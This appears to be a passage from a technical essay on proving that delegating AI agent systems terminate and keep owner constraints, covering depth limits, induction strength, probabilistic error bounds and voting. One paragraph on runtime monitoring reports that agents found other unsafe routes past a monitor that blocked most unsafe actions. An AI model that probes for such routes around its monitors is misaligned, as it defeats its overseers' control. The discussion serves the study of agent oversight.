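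The rule has three exemptions, and two of them are harmless. The first agent may hand over its entire task, but this adds only one unchecked handover to a chain. Read-only exploration agents are also exempt, but they can't start subagents.

The exemption for parallel work leaves a gap. An agent may start two or more subagents at once without saying what work it keeps, because Ehrlich and Blackman reason that siblings do not form a nested chain. But each sibling can split its own task again. An agent could divide "write the program" into "write the program" and "write the tests", and its first subagent could do the same, and so on forever, without the rule ever applying. The multiset argument avoids this by requiring every new task to have a lower rank than the task it replaces.

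Ehrlich and Blackman observed no runaway delegation in their evaluation, so the rule may work well in practice. But a proof requires a program to check the decrease. If the task covers 40 files, for example, the system could record which files each agent is responsible for and allow a handover only if the subagent receives some but not all of them. The number of files is then a ranking function, and no chain can have more than 39 handovers. The same check works for parallel subagents.

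The model can also propose the ranking function, as long as a program checks it. In Li and colleagues' system, a language model adds a proposed ranking function to a C program as extra code and assertions. Other programs check that the model hasn't changed what the original program does, that the assertions include all the necessary conditions, and that the assertions are true. If a check fails, the model receives an explanation and tries again.

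Using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the system proved that 333 of 358 programs terminate, 22 more than the winner of the termination category in a 2026 verification competition. The method covers programs with a single loop. An agent that writes its own control code could be required to prove that the code terminates before it runs, but no comparable check exists for a task described in ordinary language.

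### What a depth limit guarantees and what it costs

A hard depth limit needs no judgment about whether a task has become smaller. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a documentation page for the coding agent Codex, gives a default limit of one layer. It advises users to keep this limit unless they need recursive delegation, because a higher limit can lead to repeated rounds of new subagents. In OpenClaw, an agent at the limit has no tools for starting subagents, so it cannot exceed the limit whatever the model writes.

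If a user changes OpenClaw's limit, agents in existing sessions gain or lose these tools. The proof must therefore assume that nobody keeps raising the limit, because a chain can go on forever if the limit rises by one whenever the chain reaches it.

A depth limit does not stop an agent from working forever or starting one subagent after another. OpenClaw's limit on each agent's children counts only active ones, so an agent could start an endless series of subagents without going below the first layer. The verifier also needs limits on each agent's own steps and on the total number of subagents it may start. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* lists a "maxTurns" field users can set for each subagent in Claude Code. If each agent can start at most b subagents in total and the depth limit is D, a run has at most 1 + b + b² + … + bᴰ agents.

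Each model or tool call must also end, which a time limit can ensure. In Codex's mode for processing tables, each subagent has 30 minutes by default. Requests for human approval could also keep an agent waiting forever. When Codex can't ask the user for a new approval, the action fails and the parent agent receives an error. With all these limits, the verifier can prove the owner's third claim, but a task may return an error message or unfinished work.

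Some tasks need more depth than the limit allows. The puzzle with 20 variables may need a chain of 20 calls. With a limit of five, the agent at the bottom would have to handle the remaining 15 variables in a single context.

Yang and colleagues prove a general result about how a depth limit restricts what agents can solve. Suppose each agent can work with a text of length S, which may grow with the size of the problem. If the depth limit is the same for problems of every size, the agents can solve only problems that a computer could solve with memory proportional to S. A single agent that regularly summarizes its own text can solve those problems too. Without a depth limit, the agents can in principle solve every problem that a computer could solve in time exponential in S, which is widely believed to be a larger class.

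Extra depth can also lower accuracy and slow the system down. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) compared depths of one and two in recursive language models. On a simple search task, DeepSeek v3.2's accuracy fell from 85 to 70 percent, and its average time rose from 89 to 345 seconds. On a harder task, accuracy fell from 42.1 to 33.7 percent. In some runs, the system kept making new calls to verify answers it already had. Each result comes from a single run on 20 questions, so the fall from 85 to 70 percent is a difference of three questions. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5's scores kept rising up to depth 3 on one task, so the best depth limit depends on the task and probably on the model.

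The limit can vary by task. λ-RLM calculates the depth from the length of the text. For other tasks, the first agent could examine the task and then set the counter once. The rank is then a pair that starts at (1, 0) and changes to (0, n) when the agent chooses n, after which the second number decreases by one at each handover. A chain can have any finite depth, but it can't continue forever. The owner can no longer calculate the maximum depth before the run, so a separate limit on spending is still useful.

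In *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems*, Guha, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed step counts suit neither easy tasks nor hard ones, and propose stopping when a system's conclusions have settled. At each step, the system compares the result of adding new evidence before revising its conclusions with the result of revising them first. It stops when the average difference over several steps falls below a threshold. They do not prove that the average will ever fall below the threshold, or that the answer is right when it does. Such a rule could save time by ending some runs early, but the system would still need a counter to guarantee that every run ends.

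## How strong an induction principle the verifier needs

The termination proofs so far have assumed that the verifier can use induction along counters, pairs and multisets. When a program checks the proof, the axioms of a formal theory must justify that induction, and theories of whole numbers differ mainly in which properties they allow induction on. If the theory is too weak, the verifier may be unable to prove a true claim about an agent, even with a correct description of that agent.

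### What escapes a solver without induction

Ordinary first-order solvers, such as the one that checked lines of reasoning for Feng and colleagues, have no induction axioms. Murali, Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Complete first-order reasoning for functional programs*, work out what such solvers miss. They study tools like Liquid Haskell, which verifies programs in the language Haskell. The tool replaces calls to a function by the function's definition, repeatedly if necessary, and passes the resulting formulas to a solver. One of their examples is addition, which two rules define:

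- 0 + m = m
- (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1

The claim n + 0 = n is true for every whole number n. For n = 3, the tool can prove it by applying the second rule three times and then the first. For an unspecified n, the tool never reaches the first rule, no matter how many times it applies the second.

Murali and colleagues prove that more effort would not help. For a broad class of definitions, the method can prove exactly those claims that hold in every structure satisfying the axioms and definitions. So if it can't prove a true claim, the claim is false in some structure that satisfies those axioms and definitions. Such a structure is a nonstandard model, because it contains more than the ordinary numbers.

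In the model for this example, a second family of elements, …, −2′, −1′, 0′, 1′, 2′, …, follows the ordinary numbers. Adding 1 to i′ gives (i + 1)′. Every element except 0 has a predecessor, as it should, but counting down from 0′ gives −1′, −2′ and so on, and never reaches 0. The rules for addition therefore don't determine what 0′ + 0 is, and the model can have i′ + 0 = (i + 1)′. The second rule still holds, since (i + 1)′ + 0 is (i + 2)′, which is one more than i′ + 0. But n + 0 = n is false for every element with a prime.

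An induction axiom for the property "n + 0 = n" excludes this model. The base case, 0 + 0 = 0, is true in the model, and so is the step case, because its assumption is false for the primed elements. The axiom therefore implies that every element has the property, but the primed elements do not. In Liquid Haskell, the user supplies the induction by writing the proof as a function that calls itself on n − 1. The solver checks only the base case and the step from n to n + 1, for which the two rules are enough.

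A proof may need several inductions. To show that n + m = m + n, Murali and colleagues add the fact just proved and try induction on n. The attempt fails in another nonstandard model, where i′ + j′ is (i + j + 1)′ if j is at least 0, and (i + j − 1)′ otherwise. The induction hypothesis holds for −1′ and −1′, since swapping two equal numbers changes nothing. But it fails for the next case, 0′ and −1′, because 0′ + (−1′) = −2′ and −1′ + 0′ = 0′. The proof succeeds once they add a second fact, n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1, which also needs its own induction.

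The same thing happens to agents with depth counters. An agent with counter 0 returns, and an agent with counter n + 1 returns if its subagent with counter n does. These rules don't determine whether an agent with counter 0′ returns, because the counters below it, −1′, −2′ and so on, never reach 0. A solver without induction therefore can't prove that every agent with a counter returns, even though no real agent has the counter 0′. No list of first-order axioms, however strong, rules out all nonstandard models with such elements, but each induction axiom forces the extra elements to behave more like ordinary numbers.

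### Which properties a theory allows induction on

Logicians classify a property by the searches needed to check it. Checking "One of the first n payments was over 10 dollars" requires searching at most n payments, so the formula is bounded. "There is a step at which the agent returns" contains an unbounded "there is", so the search has no known end, and not finding such a step so far doesn't show that there isn't one.

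Induction on bounded formulas is enough for most of the safety proofs so far. We can write any finite run as a list of states. The statement "state number i in this list satisfies the invariant" is bounded if a program can check the invariant in a known time. Induction on i then proves the statement for every state in the list, and the same proof works for lists of every length. Proving the owner's claims about money and files therefore takes very little logical strength.

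Proving that something eventually happens takes stronger induction. A theory proves a function total if it proves that some program for the function returns an output on every input. With induction only on bounded formulas, the provably total functions grow no faster than polynomials. Adding an axiom that 2ⁿ exists for every n raises this limit to towers of powers of fixed height.

The next theory on the scale is IΣ₁ (I-Sigma-1), which allows induction on properties with one unbounded "there is" in front of a bounded formula. *Unprovability results involving braids* (Carlucci, Dehornoy and Weiermann, 2007) explains that the provably total functions of IΣ₁ are exactly the primitive recursive ones. These are the functions a program can compute when the number of rounds in each loop is known before that loop begins. Addition, powers and towers of powers of any height are primitive recursive.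 According to the paper, most ordinary mathematics that can be stated in the language of IΣ₁ can also be proved in it.

The textbook *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) shows where the limit comes from by turning each proof in IΣ₁ into a bound on a search. Suppose the theory proves by induction that for every n there is a suitable number y. The base case bounds the search for y when n = 0. The step case gives a function g such that if a search up to b finds a suitable y for n, a search up to g(b) finds one for n + 1. A loop that applies g to the first bound n times therefore gives a bound for n. Each induction adds one such loop, and a proof contains only finitely many inductions, so the final bound is primitive recursive.

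The theories IΣ₂, IΣ₃ and so on allow induction on properties with two, three or more alternating searches. For example, "there is a budget with which every task returns" has two. Each theory proves more than the one before it. Peano arithmetic (PA) combines them all and allows induction on every property stated with whole numbers, addition, multiplication and logical words.

### Tasks that multiply before they disappear

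A small example separates IΣ₁ from PA. An agent has a list of tasks, each with a rank, and always works on the newest. At step s, the agent finishes that task if its rank is 0, and replaces it with s tasks of rank r − 1 if its rank r is above 0.

Starting from a single task of rank 3, the run goes as follows:

- Step 1 replaces the task with one task of rank 2.
- Step 2 replaces that with two tasks of rank 1.
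- Step 3 replaces the newer of these with three tasks of rank 0, and steps 4 to 6 finish them.
- Step 7 replaces the other task of rank 1 with seven tasks of rank 0, and steps 8 to 14 finish them.

To calculate longer runs, let fᵣ(s) be the first free step after a task of rank r that begins at step s. A task of rank 0 takes one step, so f₀(s) = s + 1. A task of rank r + 1 takes one step to split and then leaves s tasks of rank r to do in turn, so we get its value by starting from s + 1 and applying fᵣ s times. This gives f₁(s) = 2s + 1 and f₂(s) = 2ˢ(s + 2) − 1. For a task of rank 4 that begins at step 1,

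f₄(1) = f₃(2) = f₂(f₂(3)) = f₂(39) = 2³⁹ × 41 − 1 = 22,539,988,369,407.

| Rank of the first task | Steps until nothing is left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 22,539,988,369,406 |

At one step per second, the last run would take about 714,000 years. For rank 5, even an intermediate value in the calculation, f₃(3), has more than 10³⁰ digits. The numbers get this large because tasks split into more pieces at later steps. If every task split into two regardless of the step, a task of rank 4 would take only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 steps.

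The multiset argument shows that every run still ends. To see how much induction the proof needs, let T(r) be the statement that whenever a task of rank r begins, there is a later step at which the agent has finished it and everything that came from it. T(0) is obvious. To get from T(r) to T(r + 1), we prove by induction on k that there is a step at which the agent has finished the first k of the s pieces. That property has one unbounded "there is", so IΣ₁ allows this induction on k.

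The verifier does this r times for rank r, so IΣ₁ has a proof for each fixed rank, but the proofs get longer as r rises. A single proof for all ranks would prove T(r) by induction on r. T(r) is the statement that for every starting step there is a finishing step, so it has an unbounded "for every" in front of the "there is". PA allows induction on statements of this form, but IΣ₁ does not.

No proof in IΣ₁ can get around this. The number of steps, as a function of the rank, eventually exceeds every primitive recursive function, and IΣ₁ can't prove such a function total. The standard example is the Ackermann function, which combines a sequence of increasingly fast-growing functions. Carlucci and colleagues note that IΣ₁ proves each function in the sequence total, but not the combination.

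### Measuring theories with ordinals

Ordinals extend counting beyond the whole numbers. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on up to ω·2, later ω², and much later ω^ω. Ordinals measure how complicated a well-founded order is. Zach explains that pairs of whole numbers in dictionary order have the ordinal ω². In the example of the agents that pass on documents and questions, two documents and one question correspond to ω·2 + 1, which is larger than ω + 50, the ordinal for one document and 50 questions.

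For the ranked tasks, each task of rank r counts as ω^r. Two tasks of rank 3 and five of rank 0 give a total of ω³·2 + 5. Replacing one ω³ with any finite number of copies of ω² lowers the total, and the same holds for other ranks, so every step lowers the total. All these totals are below ω^ω. Although ω is infinite, each total can be written as a finite expression, and a simple program can determine which of two totals is smaller.

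Transfinite induction is well-founded induction along such an order. Logicians measure a theory's strength by the first ordinal for which it cannot prove this principle, though the definition needs adjusting for theories weaker than IΣ₁. For IΣ₁ this ordinal is ω^ω. For PA it is ε₀ (epsilon-zero), the first ordinal larger than ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and all further such towers.

Gerhard Gentzen proved the result for PA. As Zach describes, PA can prove induction up to each ordinal below ε₀, but not up to ε₀ itself. Induction up to ε₀ implies that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The result depends on describing the ordinals in the natural way, since an artificial description of a short order can encode a hard question.

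The same ordinals also label a series of ever faster-growing functions, the Hardy functions. The function labelled 0 returns n itself, and the function labelled α + 1 has the same value at n as the function labelled α has at n + 1. A limit ordinal such as ω has no immediate predecessor, so its function takes its value at n from the function labelled by the n-th term of a fixed sequence approaching the limit. For ω this sequence is 1, 2, 3, …, which gives 2n. The label ω² gives n × 2ⁿ, and ω^ω gives a version of the Ackermann function. According to *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024), each function that PA proves total eventually stays below the Hardy function for some label below ε₀.

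| Induction allowed on | Provably total functions | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (basic axioms only) | Addition, multiplication and little more | – |
| Bounded formulas | Polynomial growth, or fixed towers of powers with an extra axiom | – |
| One unbounded "there is" (IΣ₁) | Primitive recursive functions | ω^ω |
| All arithmetical properties (PA) | Functions computable by primitive recursion from a Hardy function with a label below ε₀ | ε₀ |

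### The hydra game

Kirby and Paris (1982), in *Accessible independence results for Peano arithmetic*, describe a game that Hercules always wins against a hydra, although PA can't prove that the game always ends. The hydra is a finite tree that grows up from a root, and its heads are the tips of the branches. At stage n, Hercules chops off one head. If the head grew directly from the root, nothing grows back. Otherwise, the hydra grows n new copies of the node that carried the head, along with everything still above it, and attaches them to the node just below. Hercules wins when only the root is left.

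The ranked tasks are a simple case of this game. Suppose the hydra consists of necks attached to the root, each carrying some heads. A neck with r heads behaves like a task of rank r. Chopping off a head at stage n leaves the neck with r − 1 heads and adds n copies of it, making n + 1 such necks, which matches step n + 1 in the task example. So if Hercules always attacks a neck with the fewest heads, the fight against a single neck with three heads lasts 22,539,988,369,405 stages. This is one fewer than the number of steps the task of rank 4 takes, because that task's first step only turns it into a task of rank 3.

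In taller hydras, the copied part may contain branches that branch again, so a single number can no longer rank a neck. Kirby and Paris therefore give each node an ordinal. A head has the ordinal 0, and any other node has the sum of ω^α over the ordinals α of the nodes directly above it, with the largest first. A neck with three heads has ω⁰ + ω⁰ + ω⁰ = 3, so a hydra with only that neck has the ordinal ω³. Every chop lowers the ordinal of the whole hydra, whichever head Hercules chooses and however many copies grow back. These ordinals are all below ε₀, and no sequence of them can decrease forever, so Hercules can't lose.

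PA cannot prove that every strategy a program could follow will beat the hydra. The height of the hydra determines how much induction the proof needs. Kirby and Paris show that IΣ₁ is too weak for hydras of height 2, and in general IΣₖ is too weak for height k + 1. PA can handle any fixed height, because the ordinals then stay below a fixed tower of ω's, but it can't handle all heights in one proof, much like the situation with ranks in IΣ₁.

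### Goodstein sequences

Kirby and Paris prove the same about a process that involves only numbers. The process starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way, and their exponents, until no number larger than 2 appears. For example, 266 = 2⁸ + 2³ + 2 becomes 2^(2^(2+1)) + 2^(2+1) + 2. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next number. The next step writes that number in base 3 in the same way, replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. After 266, the next three numbers are roughly 10³⁸, 10⁶¹⁶ and 10^10,000.

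The sequence that begins with 3 is short: 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The one that begins with 4 starts slowly, but it runs for a very long time. Replacing the base by ω in each number gives an ordinal, and these ordinals show what happens:

| Base | Number | Written in that base | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
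| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

Each term of a Goodstein sequence corresponds to an ordinal below ε₀. Changing the base leaves the ordinal the same, and subtracting 1 lowers it, so the ordinals fall even while the terms grow. Induction up to ε₀ therefore proves that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. Starting from 4, this takes 3 × 2^402,653,211 − 3 steps, a number with about 121 million digits.

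The Hardy functions give the number of steps directly. The sequence that starts from 2² has the label ω^ω. At 3, the Hardy function with this label has the same value as the one with the label ω³, which is found by applying n × 2ⁿ three times, beginning with n = 3. This gives 24, then 402,653,184, and then 3 × 2^402,653,211, and the number of steps is this last value minus 3. Starting from 2^(2²) = 16 gives the label ω^(ω^ω). With taller towers of 2's, the labels climb toward ε₀, so the lengths eventually outgrow every Hardy function with a fixed label below ε₀. If PA could prove that all the sequences end, it would prove total a function that grows faster than any function it can prove total.

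*A short proof of two recently discovered independence results* (Cichon 1983) proved the theorem from known facts about such function hierarchies. Kirby and Paris had constructed a nonstandard model that satisfies all the axioms of PA but contains a number whose Goodstein sequence never reaches 0. That number is a tower of 2's of nonstandard height. It plays the same part as 0′ in the addition example, but this time PA's induction axioms don't exclude it.

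The textbook gives a similar result for IΣ₁, using sequences in which the base changes but the numbers in the exponents do not. Starting from 42 = 2⁵ + 2³ + 2, the next numbers are 272, 1,089, 3,250, 7,991 and 17,091. The ordinals assigned to the terms stay below ω^ω. PA proves that all of these sequences end, but IΣ₁ does not.

Reuben Goodstein had shown in 1944 that his sequences end, even when the base grows along an arbitrary non-decreasing sequence. *Ackermann and Goodstein go functorial* (2020) notes that this general theorem is equivalent to the well-foundedness of ε₀. But the language of PA can't state it, because it concerns all such sequences of bases at once. Kirby and Paris showed that PA can't prove even the simplest case, in which the base rises by 1 at each step. In *Goodstein's theorem revisited* (2014), Rathjen proves their result with tools that were arguably available in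 the 1940s or 1950s, and argues that Goodstein and Gentzen both deserve more credit for such results.

For each individual starting number, PA proves that the sequence ends, if only by writing out the whole calculation, but it can't prove the general statement that the sequence ends for all starting numbers.

### Theories with longer inductions

One can add induction up to ε₀ to PA as a new axiom, and the resulting theory proves that Hercules wins and that Goodstein sequences end. Other processes lie beyond that theory. *Predicatively unprovable termination of the Ackermannian Goodstein process* (2019) describes a variant that writes numbers with the Ackermann function instead of powers. Its sequences also end, but no predicative proof can show it. (Predicative reasoning, roughly, never defines a set by referring to a collection that already contains it.)

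Much stronger theories are about sets of numbers as well as numbers. *A Reflection Calculus for Bar Induction and the Linearity of Consistency Strength* (Pakhomov and Lazar, 2026) analyzes one that allows transfinite induction along every well-order, rather than along a fixed list of ordinals. To use a particular order, a verifier still has to prove that it is a well-order. The theory's ordinal is the Bachmann–Howard ordinal, which is far larger than ε₀. No sound theory whose axioms a program can list is the strongest, because for each one there is a computable well-order that it can't prove to be a well-order.

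In practice, verifiers rarely need a stronger induction principle than they have. Lean, the proof assistant in which David and colleagues checked their theorem about gates, has a logic far stronger than PA. It allows induction along any order that the user has proved well-founded, and its mathematical library includes the ordinals. This is enough to prove that the hydra game always ends. Most automatic termination checkers use only a small part of this strength. Murali and colleagues observe that they typically rank calls by lists of whole numbers, often based on the size of the data. For lists of a fixed length k, the ordinal is ω^k, which is below ω^ω.

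### When strength matters and when the step case is missing

A fixed depth limit removes the need for strong induction if each agent can also start only a limited number of subagents and take a limited number of steps. These limits bound in advance how far the verifier must search for the end of the run, so induction on bounded formulas is enough.

The limit on the number of subagents is essential here. In the ranked-task example, a task of rank 4 never has more than four levels below it, yet the run takes over 22 trillion steps because the number of pieces keeps growing. A proof that such a run ends is of little use to an owner. If each step cost one cent, the agent with 100 dollars would stop after 10,000 steps, while still working on the eighth of the 39 rank-1 tasks it created at step 39. Proving that it stops requires only counting down from 10,000.

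Logical strength can matter for an agent whose nesting has no limit fixed in advance and whose tasks multiply as it works. Much more commonly, it matters because the verifier is an automatic tool with little or no induction. In that case, the user can supply the induction by hand, as Liquid Haskell users do, or move the proof to a stronger system.

A theory can fail to prove that an agent always returns even if the agent's runs are not long. Suppose an agent receives a number n and searches all PA proofs of up to n symbols. It returns if none of them ends in a contradiction and loops forever if one does. Since PA is consistent, the agent always returns, and the owner can calculate how long the search may take. But PA can't prove that the agent always returns, because this would amount to proving that PA is consistent. The strength of the verifier's theory can therefore matter for agents that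 act on the results of proof searches, even if they start no subagents.

For most agents, the obstacle is that nobody has proved a step case. Transfinite induction up to ε₀, for example, wouldn't turn Ehrlich and Blackman's rule into a termination proof, because no program checks that the delegated task is smaller. It also wouldn't help prove that a subagent's summary always repeats the owner's prohibitions. Induction can extend a proved step to chains of every length, but the step here is a fact about a language model's behavior, which axioms about numbers can't prove.

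The 33 processor checks that Su and colleagues' system failed to prove are a milder case. A processor core has finitely many states, and every true safety property of a finite system has an inductive invariant. The system failed to find the invariants in the time it had, and a stronger theory would not have helped it find them.

A counterexample can show the verifier whether the proof needs a stronger invariant or another induction axiom. The step case fails at the state with 100 dollars spent and 50 remaining. That state consists of ordinary numbers, so more induction axioms would not rule it out, and the verifier has to strengthen the invariant. The counter 0′ exists only in a nonstandard model, and an induction axiom rules it out. But automatic tools do not always provide a counterexample. When a claim holds for all ordinary numbers but fails in a nonstandard model, a tool may keep expanding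 definitions until it runs out of time, and the user then has to work out which fact still needs to be proved by induction.

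## Steps that keep the property only with high probability

If a developer can't prove that a subagent's summary always repeats the owner's prohibitions, they can still measure how often it does. Suppose the instruction "do not change any file" is passed on in 999 of every 1,000 handovers. The step case then holds with probability 1 − e, where e is 0.001. Induction still works, but its conclusion gets weaker as the chain gets longer.

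### How small errors add up

Suppose each handover keeps the prohibition with probability at least 1 − e, whatever happened before it. By induction, the first n handovers all keep it with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ. If the errors are independent and each has probability exactly e, the probability is exactly (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.001, this bound is 90 percent after 100 handovers, 37 percent after 1,000 and less than 0.005 percent after 10,000. For any fixed e above zero, the bound approaches zero as n grows, so it gives no guarantee for an unbounded chain.

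Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how long a chain can be for a given chance of success. If each step has error probability e and a single error ruins the task, a chain can run for about ln s / ln(1 − e) steps and still succeed with probability s. With e = 0.001, that is 693 steps for a 50 percent chance of success but only 10 steps for a 99 percent chance. Reducing e tenfold makes both figures about ten times larger.

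The probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the errors are independent (the union bound). For 100 handovers with an error rate of 0.1 percent each, the bound is 10 percent, close to the exact 9.5 percent for independent errors. The true probability could be much lower if errors tend to occur together. For example, if one run in a thousand uses a faulty model that drops the prohibition at every handover, and the other runs have no errors, the chain fails only 0.1 percent of the time.

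Dependence between errors can also raise the failure rate. Suppose that in every run of 1,000 handovers, exactly one, at a random position, drops the prohibition. Each handover has an error rate of 0.1 percent, but every run fails, whereas about 63 percent would fail if the errors were independent. The union bound still holds, since 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. The bound (1 − e)ⁿ does not apply, because after 999 successes the last handover is certain to fail.

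Showing that an error rate is low enough takes a lot of testing. If a developer sees no failure in 3,000 independent trials, the error rate is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. For a chain of 1,000 handovers to succeed 99 percent of the time, the error rate per handover has to be about 0.001 percent, and confirming that takes roughly 300,000 trials without a failure. The trials must also resemble the situations that arise deep in a chain.

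The same arithmetic applies to monitors that catch most bad actions. Dantas and colleagues conclude that runtime monitoring gives guarantees only for single steps or short horizons. They cite a study in which 94 percent of unsafe actions were blocked, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. An agent that keeps trying will probably get past an imperfect monitor eventually, as it would a trained checker of reasoning.

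### Error rates that an unbounded chain can survive

An unbounded chain can keep a property with high probability if the error probabilities have a finite sum. Suppose the error rate at step n is at most 0.01/(n(n + 1)). This bound is 0.5 percent at step 1, about 0.17 percent at step 2 and about one in 100 million at step 1,000. Since 1/(n(n + 1)) = 1/n − 1/(n + 1), the bounds for all steps add up to 0.01. By the union bound, the chain has at most a 1 percent chance of ever failing, however long it runs.

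An error rate that approaches zero can still add up to unlimited risk. If the error rate at step n is 0.01/n, the sum of the rates grows without limit, and a failure is certain to come eventually if the errors are independent. However, the chance of having had no failure falls below one half only after roughly 10³⁰ steps, so an owner might not care that failure is eventually certain.

Correction offers a different kind of guarantee. Suppose a subagent that never received the prohibition has a 50 percent chance of restoring it by rereading the owner's original instructions. Let g be the probability that an agent at some depth has the prohibition. If r is the chance of restoring it, the probability one level down is

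(1 − e)g + r(1 − g).

With e = 0.001 and r = 0.5, algebra shows that if g is at least r/(r + e), or about 99.8 percent, the next value of g is too. The first agent is certain to have the prohibition, so by induction an agent at any depth has it with probability at least 99.8 percent.

This claim applies to each agent separately. A long enough chain will almost certainly lose the prohibition, regain it and lose it again. Correction works well for mistakes that someone can undo, such as an omission from a summary. But if an agent without the prohibition overwrites a file, restoring the instruction later does not restore the file. Suppose 1 percent of agents without the prohibition overwrite a file. Then up to about one handover in 50,000 leads to an overwritten file, and the chance that the whole chain avoids this once again approaches zero. Correction makes the harm much rarer, but the total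 risk would be limited only if the probabilities of harm at each handover had a finite sum.

Another form of correction is to repeat a step until a checker accepts the result. *Probabilistic Simple Types for Almost-Sure Termination* (Heijltjes, 2026) gives rules for calculating the outcome of such loops. In one example, each round gives heads with probability 1/2, tails with probability 1/4 and another round with probability 1/4. The loop gives heads with probability 2/3 and tails with probability 1/3, because repeating a round doesn't change the ratio of heads to tails. Suppose each attempt at a summary is right and accepted 90 percent of the time, wrong and accepted 0.1 percent of the time, and rejected otherwise. After retries, the error rate is still 0.001/0.901, or about 0.11 percent, because retries replace only the summaries that the checker rejects.

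The owner's claim that every task returns is easier to support if each round of a loop has the same chance of ending it. However small that chance is, the probability that the loop is still running approaches zero as the rounds continue. Heijltjes calls this almost-sure termination, meaning termination with probability one. An endless run is still possible in principle, and the wait may be long. In the full programming language that Heijltjes describes, one program terminates with probability one but has an infinite expected running time.

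### Supermartingale certificates

An error rate often depends on the state, so a verifier needs something more flexible than a list of numbers. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected value after the next step is never greater than its value now. To bound the chance of ever reaching a bad state, the verifier looks for a function V of the state with three properties:

- V is never negative.
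- V is at least 1 in every bad state.
- From any state that is not bad, the expected value of V after the next step is at most its current value.

The probability of ever reaching a bad state is then at most V(start). More generally, by Ville's inequality, the probability that V ever reaches a threshold c is at most V(start)/c.

The proof is also by induction, on the number of steps n, with V held fixed once it reaches c. The expected value of V after n steps is at most V(start). It is also at least c times the probability that V has reached c by then, so that probability is at most V(start)/c. The bound is the same for every n, so it covers runs of any length. An ordinary inductive invariant is the special case in which V is 0 wherever the invariant holds and 1 everywhere else. V then starts at 0, so the probability of a violation is 0.

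As an example, suppose an agent trades with a reserve of 10 dollars. Each trade gains a dollar with probability at least 2/3, whatever happened before, and otherwise loses a dollar. The bad state is an empty reserve. Let V be (1/2)^x, where x is the reserve. A gain halves V and a loss doubles it, so the expected value after a trade is at most

(2/3)(V/2) + (1/3)(2V) = V.

V is 1 when the reserve is empty and 1/1,024 at the start. The agent therefore has less than a 0.1 percent chance of ever running out of money, no matter how many trades it makes. The trades need not be independent, as long as the chance of a gain is never below 2/3.

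Now suppose the owner withdraws any money above 10 dollars. When the reserve is exactly 10 dollars, a gain leaves it unchanged and a loss lowers it, so the expected value of V rises by a third. The certificate fails only at this state, but no other choice of V would fix it. If the chance of a loss is always 1/3, the chance that any given ten trades are all losses is 1 in 59,049. A long enough run will contain ten losses in a row, which empty even a full reserve. A fixed safety margin can delay failure for a long time, but an unbounded run with constant risk needs a margin that can grow.

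### Voting on every step

Voting is a way to lower the error rate without a better model. Let three agents take the same step independently, each with a 99 percent chance of being right, and let the majority decide. If wrong answers always agree, which is the worst case, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 0.0298 percent. A chain of 1,000 steps then succeeds about 74 percent of the time, compared with 0.004 percent without voting. Longer chains need more votes:

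| Votes per step | Error per step | Success over 1,000 steps | Over 10,000 steps | Over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 0.0298% | 74% | 5% | almost 0 |
| 5 | 0.00099% | 99% | 91% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 0.000034% | 99.97% | 99.7% | 71% |
| 9 | 0.0000012% | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 99% |

Any fixed number of votes leaves a fixed error rate, so over an unbounded chain the success rate still approaches zero. But every two extra votes make errors about 30 times rarer, so the number of votes only needs to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the chain's length.

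*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that uses fewer votes on easy steps by sampling answers only until one leads every other by k votes. Suppose there is only one wrong alternative and each vote is right with probability p. The right answer's lead then rises with each right vote and falls with each wrong one, like the trader's reserve, and the wrong answer wins with probability 1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ). For p = 0.99, the probability of error is one in 9,802 when k = 2 and one in 970,300 when k = 3.

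This rule can cover a chain whose length nobody knows in advance. Suppose the system requires a lead of two for the first 10 steps, three up to step 100, four up to step 1,000, and so on. The error probabilities of all the steps then add up to about 0.11 percent. This guarantee assumes that the votes are independent and that every step is as easy as the first.

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Each call to gpt-4.1-mini proposed one move. The prompt gave the model a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. MAKER accepted an answer only when it had a lead of three votes, and discarded any answer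 that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error.

Meyerson and colleagues had first estimated the error rate on a random sample of steps, which was possible because a program can calculate the right move for each position. The rate hardly changed as the number of disks rose. In two runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times, which suggests that the errors were nearly independent. A few steps in the full run were harder for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. When they accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, instead of discarding both kinds, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than would be expected if errors were independent.

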